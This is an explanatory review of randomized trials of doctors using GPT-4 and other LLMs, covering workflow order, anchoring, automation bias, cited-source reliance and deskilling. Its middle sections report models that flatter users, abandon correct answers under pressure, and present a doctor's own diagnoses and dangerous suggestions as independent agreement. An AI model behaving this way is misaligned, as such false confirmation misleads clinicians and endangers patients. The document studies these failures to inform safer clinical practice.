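The two American trials may not disagree, and they do not establish that GPT-4 helps doctors more with treatment than with diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher on treatment and 2 points higher on diagnosis than doctors without it, so the gains differ by 4.5 points. Combining the uncertainty in both results gives an interval of roughly −3 to 12 points for that difference. If GPT-4 had helped equally in both trials, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

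In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, where the researchers asked about diagnosis in a different format, GPT-4 also raised doctors' scores on the diagnostic questions. This is evidence against a simple divide in which the chatbot helps doctors with treatment but not with diagnosis.

#### Room for improvement

Doctors without GPT-4 scored 74% in the diagnosis trial and 36% in the treatment trial, so those in the diagnosis trial had less room to improve. The large gain in Pakistan, where scores also started low, fits this explanation.

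But GPT-4's own score shows that the doctors were not close to the top of the diagnosis scale. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors with conventional resources on diagnosis, but only 7.3 points higher on treatment. Doctors with access to it gained about an eighth of that lead in the diagnosis trial and nearly nine tenths in the treatment trial. These fractions are very uncertain, because GPT-4's lead is uncertain in both trials. Still, doctors seem to have gained less from GPT-4 on diagnosis even though they had more to gain.

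#### What a list can add

The scoring is a better explanation. Chatbots are good at producing lists, and the treatment rubric gave points for many considerations that the vignette did not mention, such as a stroke-risk score or the cost of a heart monitor. GPT-4 could remind doctors of these. The diagnosis grid, by contrast, had room for only three diseases, which most doctors could probably think of unaided, and most of the other points came from findings already in the case.

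Lists can help with diagnosis when the scoring allows several answers. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a study in which 20 clinicians listed up to ten possible diagnoses for published cases. Their lists included the correct diagnosis 51.7% of the time with help from Google's AMIE and 44.4% of the time with ordinary search tools.

This explanation is also incomplete. Some of GPT-4's lead must have come from points for the evidence for and against each disease, because only 7 of the 19 points were for anything else and the doctors were already earning some of those. The doctors could have copied that evidence from GPT-4's replies, but they may have thought it pointless to write out findings they had just read.

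#### Different doctors, or different use

Differences between the doctors in the two trials are unlikely to explain the different results. The treatment trial had a larger share of attendings, but in the diagnosis trial attendings gained no more from GPT-4 than residents did (0.5 percentage points against 3, both with wide intervals), so a larger share of attendings would not be expected to produce a larger gain.

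Trust doesn't explain the pattern either. Access to GPT-4 raised scores on treatment cases, yet the interviewed doctors generally disliked its answers to the treatment case. They found the answers too broad and poorly suited to the patient, and said they relied more on their own experience. The chat logs also show that doctors skipped the chatbot more often on treatment cases.

The trials differ more clearly in the time doctors took. GPT-4 slowed doctors by about two minutes per case on treatment, but may have made them faster on diagnosis. These effects differ by about 200 seconds, with an interval of roughly 50 to 350. Perhaps doctors used the chatbot to think further about treatment and to finish sooner on diagnosis. Extra time could explain only part of the difference in scores. In the treatment trial, each additional minute was associated with a score about 0.6 percentage points higher,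 so 200 seconds would account for about 2 of the 4.5 points.

Chance and the scoring are therefore the most likely explanations. A trial could separate them by giving the same doctors both diagnosis and treatment cases, with and without a chatbot, and marking all the answers the same way. A larger vignette trial of LLM help, which aimed to enrol 249 doctors in three countries, could at least reduce the uncertainty. Syfrah, a site that copies trial registry entries, lists that trial as completed, but no results appear to have been reported.

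## Deciding whether the doctor or the AI goes first

Doctors in the diagnosis trial could use plain GPT-4 however they liked, and it barely raised their scores. For the workflow trial, Everett and colleagues kept the same six cases and 19-point scale but prescribed how the doctor and the chatbot worked together. They tested whether it matters who gives an opinion first.

### A chatbot with standing instructions

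The researchers customized GPT-4 with a system prompt, a set of instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message, and did not train the model further. They instructed GPT-4 to begin by analysing the case by itself, listing five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps. The doctors' answer form had room for only three of each, but the researchers asked GPT-4 for more to broaden the doctors' thinking.

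GPT-4 then compared its analysis with the doctor's in a table that the researchers call the synthesis. Each row listed a candidate diagnosis, whether the doctor, the AI or both had proposed it, and a short critique with the evidence for and against it. The doctor could then discuss anything in either analysis with GPT-4.

The system prompt always included requests for alternatives and for objections to a favourite diagnosis, so doctors no longer had to think of asking for them, as they had in the diagnosis trial.

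Up to five doctors joined each one-hour session online. Selin Everett, the lead author, ran every session and began by showing doctors how to paste the whole case into the chatbot. The researchers reminded them that its answers could contain errors and encouraged them to challenge it. The AI went first for 27 doctors and second for 43.

| Step | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctor pastes in the case | Doctor answers the questions using conventional resources |
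| 2 | GPT-4 gives its analysis | Doctor pastes in the case together with those answers |
| 3 | Doctor works out answers with the chatbot's help | GPT-4 gives its analysis, then the synthesis |
| 4 | Doctor can view the synthesis and discuss the case | Doctor can discuss the case |
| 5 | Doctor submits answers | Doctor revises or keeps the original answers and submits them |

### Higher scores in both orders

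Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources. They averaged 85% when the AI went first, a gain of 9.9 percentage points (95% CI 4.7 to 15), and 82% when it went second, a gain of 6.8 points (95% CI 4.0 to 9.6). GPT-4 alone averaged 87%.

Scores did not differ significantly between the two orders. Doctors scored 3.0 percentage points higher when the AI went first, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6. On the 19-point scale, that interval runs from a third of a point in favour of the AI going second to almost one and a half points in favour of it going first. Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. That is more than either group gained over conventional resources, so the trial had little chance of detecting a realistic difference.

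The AI-first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which together are worth four of the 19 points and would affect a patient most directly. It led by 8.9 percentage points (1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point out of four. The two groups scored almost the same on the rest of the form.

This advantage is less certain than its P value of 0.026 suggests. MedPath's *Diagnostic Reasoning With Customized GPT-4 Model*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, does not list this part of the score as a separate outcome. The published paper lists it as one of four secondary outcomes, and a strict correction for four tests would require a P value below 0.0125. The researchers used a t-test that ignores how many cases came from the same doctor, which tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. Everett and colleagues describe the whole trial as exploratory.

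Cases averaged 631 seconds with AI first and 688 with AI second, a difference that chance could explain (P = 0.11). The gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers removed six doctors who had not followed the instructions. But all six were in the AI-second group, so removing them could have made the two groups less alike. Still, answering, consulting the AI and then revising could plausibly take longer than answering once.

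#### What changed after a second opinion

The AI-second order has one advantage for research: it records what each doctor thought before and after consulting GPT-4. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. (These add up to 147, one more than the number of cases in that group.)

The doctors gained 102 points in the cases that improved and lost 13 in the cases that got worse. The net gain of 89 points is about 0.6 points per case, or 3.2 percentage points on the full scale. Nearly half of the 6.8-percentage-point gain came from only four of the scale's 19 points.

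In 61 cases, doctors already had full marks on this part and could not improve. Of the other 85 or so cases, around 60% had a better score after GPT-4's second opinion. The number of cases with full marks rose to 88.

Both orders also produced fewer very low scores. This could matter more to patients than the average score, since a doctor who misses the disease can do more harm than one who leaves out a supporting detail. But a correct diagnosis with little evidence also scores low on this form.

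### When the doctor anchors on the AI

Anchoring means being pulled towards an opinion seen earlier. Everett and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's opinion was more persuasive when doctors read it before forming their own. They could not measure this, because doctors in the AI-first group did not write down an opinion beforehand.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the same choice with an older kind of AI that reads X-rays. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings each one showed. Eleven saw the AI's assessments alongside the image. The other eight had to mark their own findings before seeing the AI's assessments and could then revise them.

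When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its verdict from the start also marked that finding 71% of the time, against 65% for those who answered first. On findings where experts usually agree, radiologists who saw the AI's verdict first were slightly more accurate when the AI was correct (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was incorrect (62% against 66%). Nineteen people are too few to estimate such small differences well. The effect of seeing the AI first nearly disappeared for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully.

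Answering first also had a drawback. Those eight radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 judgements after seeing the AI's verdicts, or about 5% of those where they disagreed with it. The AI was more accurate than they were overall, so they missed many useful corrections. They took about as long per image as the other group and rated the AI as less useful.

Doctors in the workflow trial seem to have been more willing than the radiologists to revise their answers. Fourteen of the 43 in the AI-second group typed nothing to GPT-4 beyond the required case and answers, yet all of them changed something afterwards. The synthesis may have helped by showing them the disagreements. The task also differed, because a doctor can add a good suggestion to a written list without admitting a mistake, while a radiologist has to change a "no" to a "yes".

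### When the AI anchors on the doctor

When the doctor went first, GPT-4 was still supposed to give an independent analysis. The system prompt told it to do so "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input". While running the sessions, Everett noticed signs that GPT-4 was not following this instruction, and the researchers investigated after the trial.

The researchers sampled 29 cases from the AI-second group and counted how many of each doctor's diagnoses also appeared in GPT-4's list, which was supposed to be independent. Some overlap is normal, because a doctor and a chatbot can reach the same diagnosis separately. To measure this normal overlap, the researchers made the same comparison using 29 analyses of the same vignettes from the AI-first group, which GPT-4 had written without seeing any doctor's answers.

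All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in GPT-4's list in 14 of the AI-second cases (48%) and one of the AI-first cases (3%). The next steps overlapped completely in 52% of the AI-second cases and 24% of the AI-first cases. The sample came from only two of the six vignettes, and the researchers used GPT-4o to decide whether two phrases meant the same thing. Neither limitation is likely to explain such a large gap in the diagnoses.

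The instruction probably failed because doctors pasted in the case and their answers together. An LLM generates its reply from all the text in the conversation, and telling it to disregard some of that text does not remove it. A radiologist can look at a scan before opening a colleague's note, but GPT-4 received the case and the doctor's answers at the same time.

This weakens a second opinion in a way that is hard to notice. Agreement is reassuring when two people reach the same diagnosis separately. If GPT-4 took a diagnosis from the doctor's answers, the synthesis could still list it as proposed by both. In the survey afterwards, 97% of doctors in the AI-second group agreed that GPT-4's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. Some of that confidence may have come from seeing GPT-4 repeat their own ideas.

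Everett and colleagues scored GPT-4's own analyses only in the AI-first group, so the trial cannot show whether the doctors' answers made GPT-4's second opinions better or worse.

#### Good and bad advice from the doctor

An overlapping team studied that question in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026). They first used GPT-4o to repeat the analysis on data from the workflow trial. When GPT-4o was given only the case, its list shared at least three diagnoses with the doctor's list 8.3% of the time. This rose to 79.4% after it received the doctor's reasoning.

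The researchers then tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult published cases, giving them input from two kinds of simulated doctor. One was an expert whose list included the correct diagnosis. The other had missed it and suggested next steps that could delay the right treatment or harm the patient. Either way, the researchers told the models to do their own analysis.

With the expert's input, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this gain is copying, since the expert's list contained the answer. With the misleading input, they included it 5.4 points less often on average, but the effect varied widely by model. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell.

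Models also repeated dangerous suggestions. GPT-4o included 77.8% of the next steps that medical raters had judged potentially fatal, compared with 25.9% for GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting and 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting. Some newer models do this less often, but a doctor who has missed the diagnosis can still get a bad plan back with the AI's apparent support.

### Sycophancy and how training can cause it

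Everett and colleagues connect GPT-4's anchoring with sycophancy, an LLM's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They trace this tendency to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training chatbots.

In RLHF, people choose the answer they prefer from each pair. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the reward model will score agreement higher, and training will make the chatbot agree more often.

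Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In the simplest version of their model, where all agreeing answers earn one score and all corrections earn another, their equations reduce to:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × (raters' odds of preferring agreement)^β

Here β measures how strongly training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. Suppose the chatbot initially agrees with a doctor's wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1). With β at 1, the chatbot will agree 39% of the time after training. With β at 3, it will agree 59% of the time, so a modest preference among raters can make agreeing with the wrong diagnosis the chatbot's usual response.

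By the same formula, training would reduce sycophancy if raters preferred corrections, because their odds of preferring agreement would be below 1. Training also has little effect on a chatbot that almost always gives the right answer beforehand. If it agrees with the error 1% of the time before training, it will do so about 3% of the time afterwards, even with β at 3. Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreement during training just enough to stop sycophancy from increasing.

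Evidence from chatbots fits this account. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* reports that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five commercial assistants across four kinds of task. They also found that human raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

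Doctors may be especially likely to trigger this behaviour. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, a review of AI systems that interpret medical images, describes a test in which confident users asked models to confirm wrong answers. The models were most likely to agree when the user claimed to be a senior physician. Even the best commercial system abandoned a correct answer 46% of the time.

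Newer models still sometimes adopt a patient's mistaken belief. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), simulated patients pressed a mistaken belief about their illness over three turns. Models switched their leading diagnosis to the patient's belief 23.2% of the time overall, and 32.1% when the belief was close to the correct diagnosis. Some models changed their leading diagnosis without adopting the patient's belief. GPT-5.6 Luna accepted a close but wrong belief in only 15.7% of cases but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%.

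Sycophancy may not fully explain what happened in the workflow trial, because the doctors there did not argue with GPT-4 or ask it to agree. Lopez and colleagues use a separate term, "content steering", for cases in which a doctor's ideas appear in a model's analysis as though the model had produced them independently. This could happen simply because the diagnoses were in the model's input and looked relevant. Training a chatbot to disagree more politely or more often would therefore not necessarily stop it from repeating a doctor's diagnoses.

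### How far the trial's design supports its claims

Everett and colleagues randomized only whether the doctor or the AI went first. They had no group that worked without AI from start to finish or that used plain GPT-4.

The 75% for conventional resources comes from the first answers of doctors in the AI-second group, so their 6.8-point gain is a before-and-after comparison. These doctors then received GPT-4's analysis and a second chance to look at the case. Some would probably have improved their answers without AI, but the trial had no group that revised unaided, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the second look alone.

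The 9.9-point gain with AI first has less of this problem, because it compares different doctors who each submitted one set of answers. But the baseline doctors probably knew from the demonstration that they could revise later, so they may have put less effort into their first answers. Any such effect was probably small, since their average of 75% is close to the median of 74% in the diagnosis trial, where doctors had no second stage.

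Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the diagnosis trial to their custom instructions. This is plausible, because the two trials used the same cases and GPT-4 alone had similar scores in both. But about a third of the doctors in the diagnosis trial had never used generative AI, against 8% in the workflow trial, and only the workflow group watched someone paste in a whole case. To isolate the effect of the instructions, researchers would need to randomly assign similar doctors to the custom version or to plain GPT-4.

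Even the comparison between the two orders involves differences other than order. Doctors in the AI-second group received the synthesis automatically, while it was optional for those in the AI-first group. The researchers also randomized whole sessions rather than individual doctors, which can leave groups less evenly matched. Doctors from Beth Israel Deaconess made up 56% of the AI-first group and 35% of the other, although the share of residents was the same in both. The statistical analysis accounted for differences between doctors and between cases, but not between sessions.

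#### Two figures for the AI alone

The paper's abstract gives GPT-4 alone a score of 90%, but its results section gives 87%. The 90% appears to be the median, which the paper reports elsewhere as 89.5%, while 87% is the average. The abstract lists the 90% alongside the doctors' averages, and the Everett and colleagues preprint has the same mismatch. On average, GPT-4 alone scored 2 points higher than doctors in the AI-first group, rather than the 5 points the abstract's figures suggest.

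Either figure may slightly understate what GPT-4 could do. The system prompt asked for seven next steps but did not ask GPT-4 to rank them, so the graders counted the first three, and a better suggestion further down earned no points. The score also comes from only 30 answers, and the paper gives no confidence interval for the comparison with doctors. As in the treatment trial, the lack of a significant difference does not show that GPT-4 and the doctors performed equally well.

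#### The "parallel analysis" that nobody tested

In its April 2026 release, Stanford said a third arrangement worked best, "parallel analysis", in which the doctor and the AI work on the case simultaneously. The trial had no such group. The phrase describes what the system prompt was meant to produce, which was two separate analyses followed by a comparison. But in the AI-first group, doctors read GPT-4's analysis before answering, and in the AI-second group, GPT-4 received the doctors' answers before responding.

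*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a trial of another way for doctors and AI to work at the same time. An AI system offered suggestions by voice while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient. The doctors heard its ideas while forming their own, so this trial did not test two independent opinions either.

#### Missing tables and a fever that wasn't there

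In 10% of AI-second cases, GPT-4 left out the synthesis, which was meant to make disagreements visible. It also gave different diagnoses to doctors who had entered the same vignette.

One doctor in the AI-first group noticed that GPT-4 had wrongly stated that a patient had a fever. The recorded temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual US threshold of 100.4 °F (38 °C), and the patient had only reported feeling feverish. When the doctor objected, GPT-4 immediately agreed and corrected itself, but a sycophantic chatbot would also have backed down if the doctor had been wrong. The researchers did not count how many similar errors doctors missed.

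### Choosing an order and keeping the AI's opinion independent

The scores alone are a weak basis for choosing between the two orders. Having the AI go first has a tentative advantage on the final diagnosis and next steps, and it may save about a minute per case. It also prevents the doctor's analysis from influencing the AI's. But if the AI misses a disease, the doctor starts from a list that omits it. Trainees may also get less practice at making their own lists.

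Putting the doctor first preserves that practice and leaves a record of the doctor's unaided judgement. A hospital could use these records to count how often the AI improves an answer and how often it makes one worse. General practice trainees in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, already typically worked this way, developing their own ideas and then using an LLM to check them. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

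Doctors who decide first may still find it hard to judge the AI's advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors who had been wrong unaided accepted correct advice from an LLM 64% of the time, but those who had been right accepted incorrect advice about a third of the time. The order may also have legal consequences. AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) reports research suggesting that jurors' views of who is responsible for an error can depend on whether a radiologist using AI reads an image once or twice.

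A hospital can let the doctor answer first and still keep the AI's analysis independent. Its software could send the model only the case, save the analysis, and hide it until the doctor has committed to an answer. A separate request could then give the model both analyses and ask for the synthesis. The doctor would follow the same steps as in the trial's AI-second order, but GPT-4 could not copy the doctor's answers into its own analysis because it would not have received them yet. This truly parallel design deserves its own trial.

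A doctor using an ordinary chatbot can do much the same by hand. The doctor starts a new conversation, pastes in the findings without a working diagnosis, and shares that diagnosis only after the chatbot has listed its own. The wording of the question also matters, because asking "Could this be pneumonia?" reveals what the doctor suspects.

Never showing the AI the doctor's opinion would waste useful information. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which combined input from several doctors improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. If the hospital asks for the AI's analysis first and shares the doctor's opinion afterwards, it keeps this benefit and can still see what the AI proposed by itself.

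Sometimes the doctor's view is already in the notes and cannot easily be removed. Lopez and colleagues found that telling a model the doctor was uncertain recovered accuracy lost to misleading input, while keeping the benefit of expert input. They also ran each model 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. With this method, models repeated 5.3% of potentially fatal suggestions, down from 32.1%, though a hospital would have to pay for the extra runs.

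Separate analyses can still contain the same mistake. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that an LLM trained largely on human medical writing may pick up the mental shortcuts that mislead doctors. It recommends that hospitals test doctors and models on the same cases. If a hospital saved both sets of answers before either side saw the other's, it could count the cases that both get wrong, which a second opinion from that model would not catch.

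## Testing what doctors do when the AI is wrong

A doctor who copies every answer from a good chatbot will score as well as the chatbot and repeat all of its mistakes. An average score cannot distinguish this doctor from one who checks the advice and corrects some of it. The Stanford-led trials provide little evidence about which of these doctors do. Everett, Bunning and colleagues counted 12 cases in which doctors' answers got worse after GPT-4's second opinion, and harm ratings in the treatment trial barely differed between groups. But neither team deliberately gave doctors wrong advice.

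### Four doctors and one AI

An average can hide a lot. Suppose an AI gets 170 of 200 cases right, or 85%, and doctors working alone get 80% right, both on the cases the AI gets right and on the cases it gets wrong.

| Doctor (invented numbers) | Right when the AI is right (170 cases) | Right when the AI is wrong (30 cases) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 136 | 24 | 80% |
| Always follows it | 170 | 0 | 85% |
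| Catches half its errors and accepts all its good advice | 170 | 15 | 92.5% |
| Catches half its errors but rejects a tenth of its good advice | 153 | 15 | 84% |

A doctor who switches from never following the AI to always following it gains 5 percentage points, but now gets 24 cases wrong that she would have got right on her own. The last doctor catches 15 of the AI's errors and still scores slightly lower than the one who always follows it. In a trial, both doctors would appear to match the AI.

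The difference would matter if the AI became less accurate, for example because a hospital used it on unfamiliar kinds of patients. If the AI's accuracy fell to 60%, the copying doctor's would too, while the last doctor's would fall only to 74%.

Accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong is called over-reliance, or automation bias. To measure it, researchers need cases in which the AI is wrong, and many studies have few or none. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency doctors looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays with help from an AI that was correct every time. The researchers acknowledge that their study therefore could not measure automation bias.

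Averages can also hide how often people change their decisions. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* compared the radiotherapy doses that evaluators chose with and without an AI's advice. The average dose did not shift significantly in most tests, but the evaluators changed 57% of their decisions for lung cancer and 47% for liver cancer, presumably raising the dose in some cases and lowering it in others.

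### Planting errors in a chatbot's advice

The most direct test with an LLM comes from Pakistan. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's answers. They could use conventional resources and, if they chose, GPT-4o's recommendation for each case. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

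*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these cases. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse as the day went on. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI instead suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, citing a muscle test that was not in the case. A doctor who reread the case could have noticed that the test was missing.

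Doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those with the planted errors averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). On the leading diagnosis alone, the first group was right in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%.

These averages include the three cases on which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. GPT-4o would not normally be wrong half the time, so the trial is a stress test. At an error rate of 15%, the same loss per faulty case would lower the average by only about 4 points. The diagnosis trial could easily have missed a loss of that size.

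The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether faulty advice is worse than no advice. An earlier American study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) made that comparison. It asked 457 clinicians to assess patients with acute respiratory failure, using an AI that made predictions from chest X-rays. When the predictions were systematically biased, the clinicians were 11.3 percentage points less accurate than they were without AI.

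#### Separating copying from coincidence

A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as an AI may not have copied it, because difficult cases can mislead both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a way to account for this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI listened to every consultation and produced suggestions, but the doctors saw them in only about half, chosen at random.

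When the AI was wrong, the doctors' leading diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not. A study that only counted shared errors would attribute all of them to the AI, though most would probably have happened anyway.

Over-reliance could explain the remaining 17-point gap, but so could chance (P = 0.09). Overall, the doctors still did better with the AI's help, including the correct diagnosis among their three candidates 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% without it. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, which is a reason for caution.

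#### Who follows wrong advice

Less experienced doctors seem more vulnerable to wrong AI advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which residents assessed breast-imaging cases, those with more training had about one-eleventh the odds of automation bias. The simulation included only 20 residents, so the size of that effect is very uncertain. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also cites higher rates of false agreement among junior trainees and non-specialists.

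The same review cites evidence that people defer to an AI more often when its output is harder to check. This is a concern for treatment advice because a doctor can compare a suggested diagnosis with the patient's findings, but may have no quick way to check whether one reasonable plan is better than another.

### When a wrong answer comes with a citation

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, from August 2026, studied errors the AI made by itself, rather than errors planted by the researchers. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines and a textbook before an LLM writes the answer, then displays the passages it used. Many hospitals and developers regard this design as a safeguard because doctors can check the source.

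Forty-six doctors from 21 countries, nearly all of them past residency, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and decided whether to change their own. This produced 736 pairs of before-and-after answers.

With help from the AI, CORA, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. They would have done better by copying CORA's answers, since it was right about 86% of the time on the pool of questions from which the researchers drew the sample.

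The doctors' judgement of the citations made a large difference to what they did next.

| Situation | Doctor judged that a citation supported the AI | Doctor judged that none did |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong at first: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

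Doctors who found the citations unconvincing almost always resisted a wrong answer. Those who found them convincing gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. (These figures account for 17 of the 23 abandoned answers. By subtraction, the other six came when CORA was right, so copying cannot explain them.)

A cited passage can seem to support a wrong answer because it concerns the right disease or drug, even if it lacks the fact that would settle the question. A busy doctor may check only that the citation is relevant. The researchers suggest that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

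The evidence for this is still thin. The bottom row of the table contains only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. They also collected the doctors' ratings after revealing CORA's answer, so being persuaded by the answer may have led doctors to rate its sources more highly, rather than the other way around. To settle this, the researchers propose pairing right and wrong answers with sources that support them, merely match the topic or contradict them.

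### Changing decisions about chest pain

The Stanford group had earlier tested whether doctors would revise a decision after reading GPT-4's advice, and whether this would worsen any bias between groups of patients (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*). This trial is easy to confuse with the diagnosis trial because both had 50 doctors.

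Each doctor watched a video of an actor describing an odd, tired feeling and shortness of breath after a walk. The actor was either a white man or a Black woman, chosen at random, and the script was the same for both. The doctors also examined a heart tracing. They then answered four multiple-choice questions about risk and treatment and could revise each answer after getting GPT-4's advice. For the first two questions, they read a response the researchers had prepared, and for the other two they used the chatbot themselves.

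On the first question, only 12% of doctors chose the correct answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Most (62%) chose to arrange a stress test within two or three days, and the other 26% would have seen the patient again in a week.

| Patient in the video | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man (25 doctors) | 47% | 65% |
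| Black woman (25 doctors) | 63% | 80% |

Accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points in both groups, and the gap between them hardly changed. Doctors had been more accurate with the Black woman from the start, the opposite of what an earlier study with the same videos found. Goh and colleagues could not explain this, but suggest that doctors may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching.

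The researchers concluded that GPT-4's advice neither introduced nor worsened bias. They found no sign that it did either, but 25 doctors per group and one clinical case are too few to rule out a modest effect. Both groups also read the same prepared response on the first two questions, so those questions tested whether doctors use identical advice differently for different patients. They could not show whether a chatbot's advice varies by patient.

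#### Good advice, by luck of timing

The trial shows that doctors will change their minds when given good advice. It provides little evidence about how they respond to bad advice, because the prepared responses were helpful. GPT-4 could not view the heart tracing, so the researchers described it in words, and their description pointed out a subtle abnormality that some doctors had missed in the image. This gave GPT-4 an advantage, but Goh and colleagues doubt that it affected the result, because the patient's risk category was the same with or without the abnormality.

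When the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, the newer version of ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test. Most doctors had initially made the same mistake, so this advice would have confirmed it. Discussing the preprint in Stanford HAI's *Doctors Receptive to AI Collaboration in Simulated Clinical Case without Introducing Bias* (2024), Goh said that working with AI leads to better outcomes "when the AI tool is good".

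### Advice labelled as AI or human

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the advice came from AI or a specialist. The study found no sign that doctors examine advice more closely when they know that a machine wrote it.

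This is not over-reliance in itself, because an unbiased doctor should follow equally good advice equally often. But it suggests that a hospital cannot expect the label "AI-generated" to make doctors more cautious. That could be a problem if an AI makes different mistakes from a specialist, such as citing a test that nobody performed, because doctors may not think to check for them.

### Whether regular use erodes skill

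Doctors may rely too much on AI when they use it, and regular use may also make them worse at working without it. The best-known measurements of this second risk come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. HMP Global Learning Network reported that the share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

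AI may not have caused the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits in ways that hurt their performance when the AI was off. Allan Tucker of Brunel University added that the endoscopy department had gone through major changes during the study.

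A larger Norwegian study found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) at least 5 millimetres across.

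| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Once it was gone, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, did not differ significantly from those at the start. They had neither lost skill nor clearly learned from the AI. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any stage.

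The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish drop. The Norwegian data make a large loss unlikely but don't rule out a moderate one.

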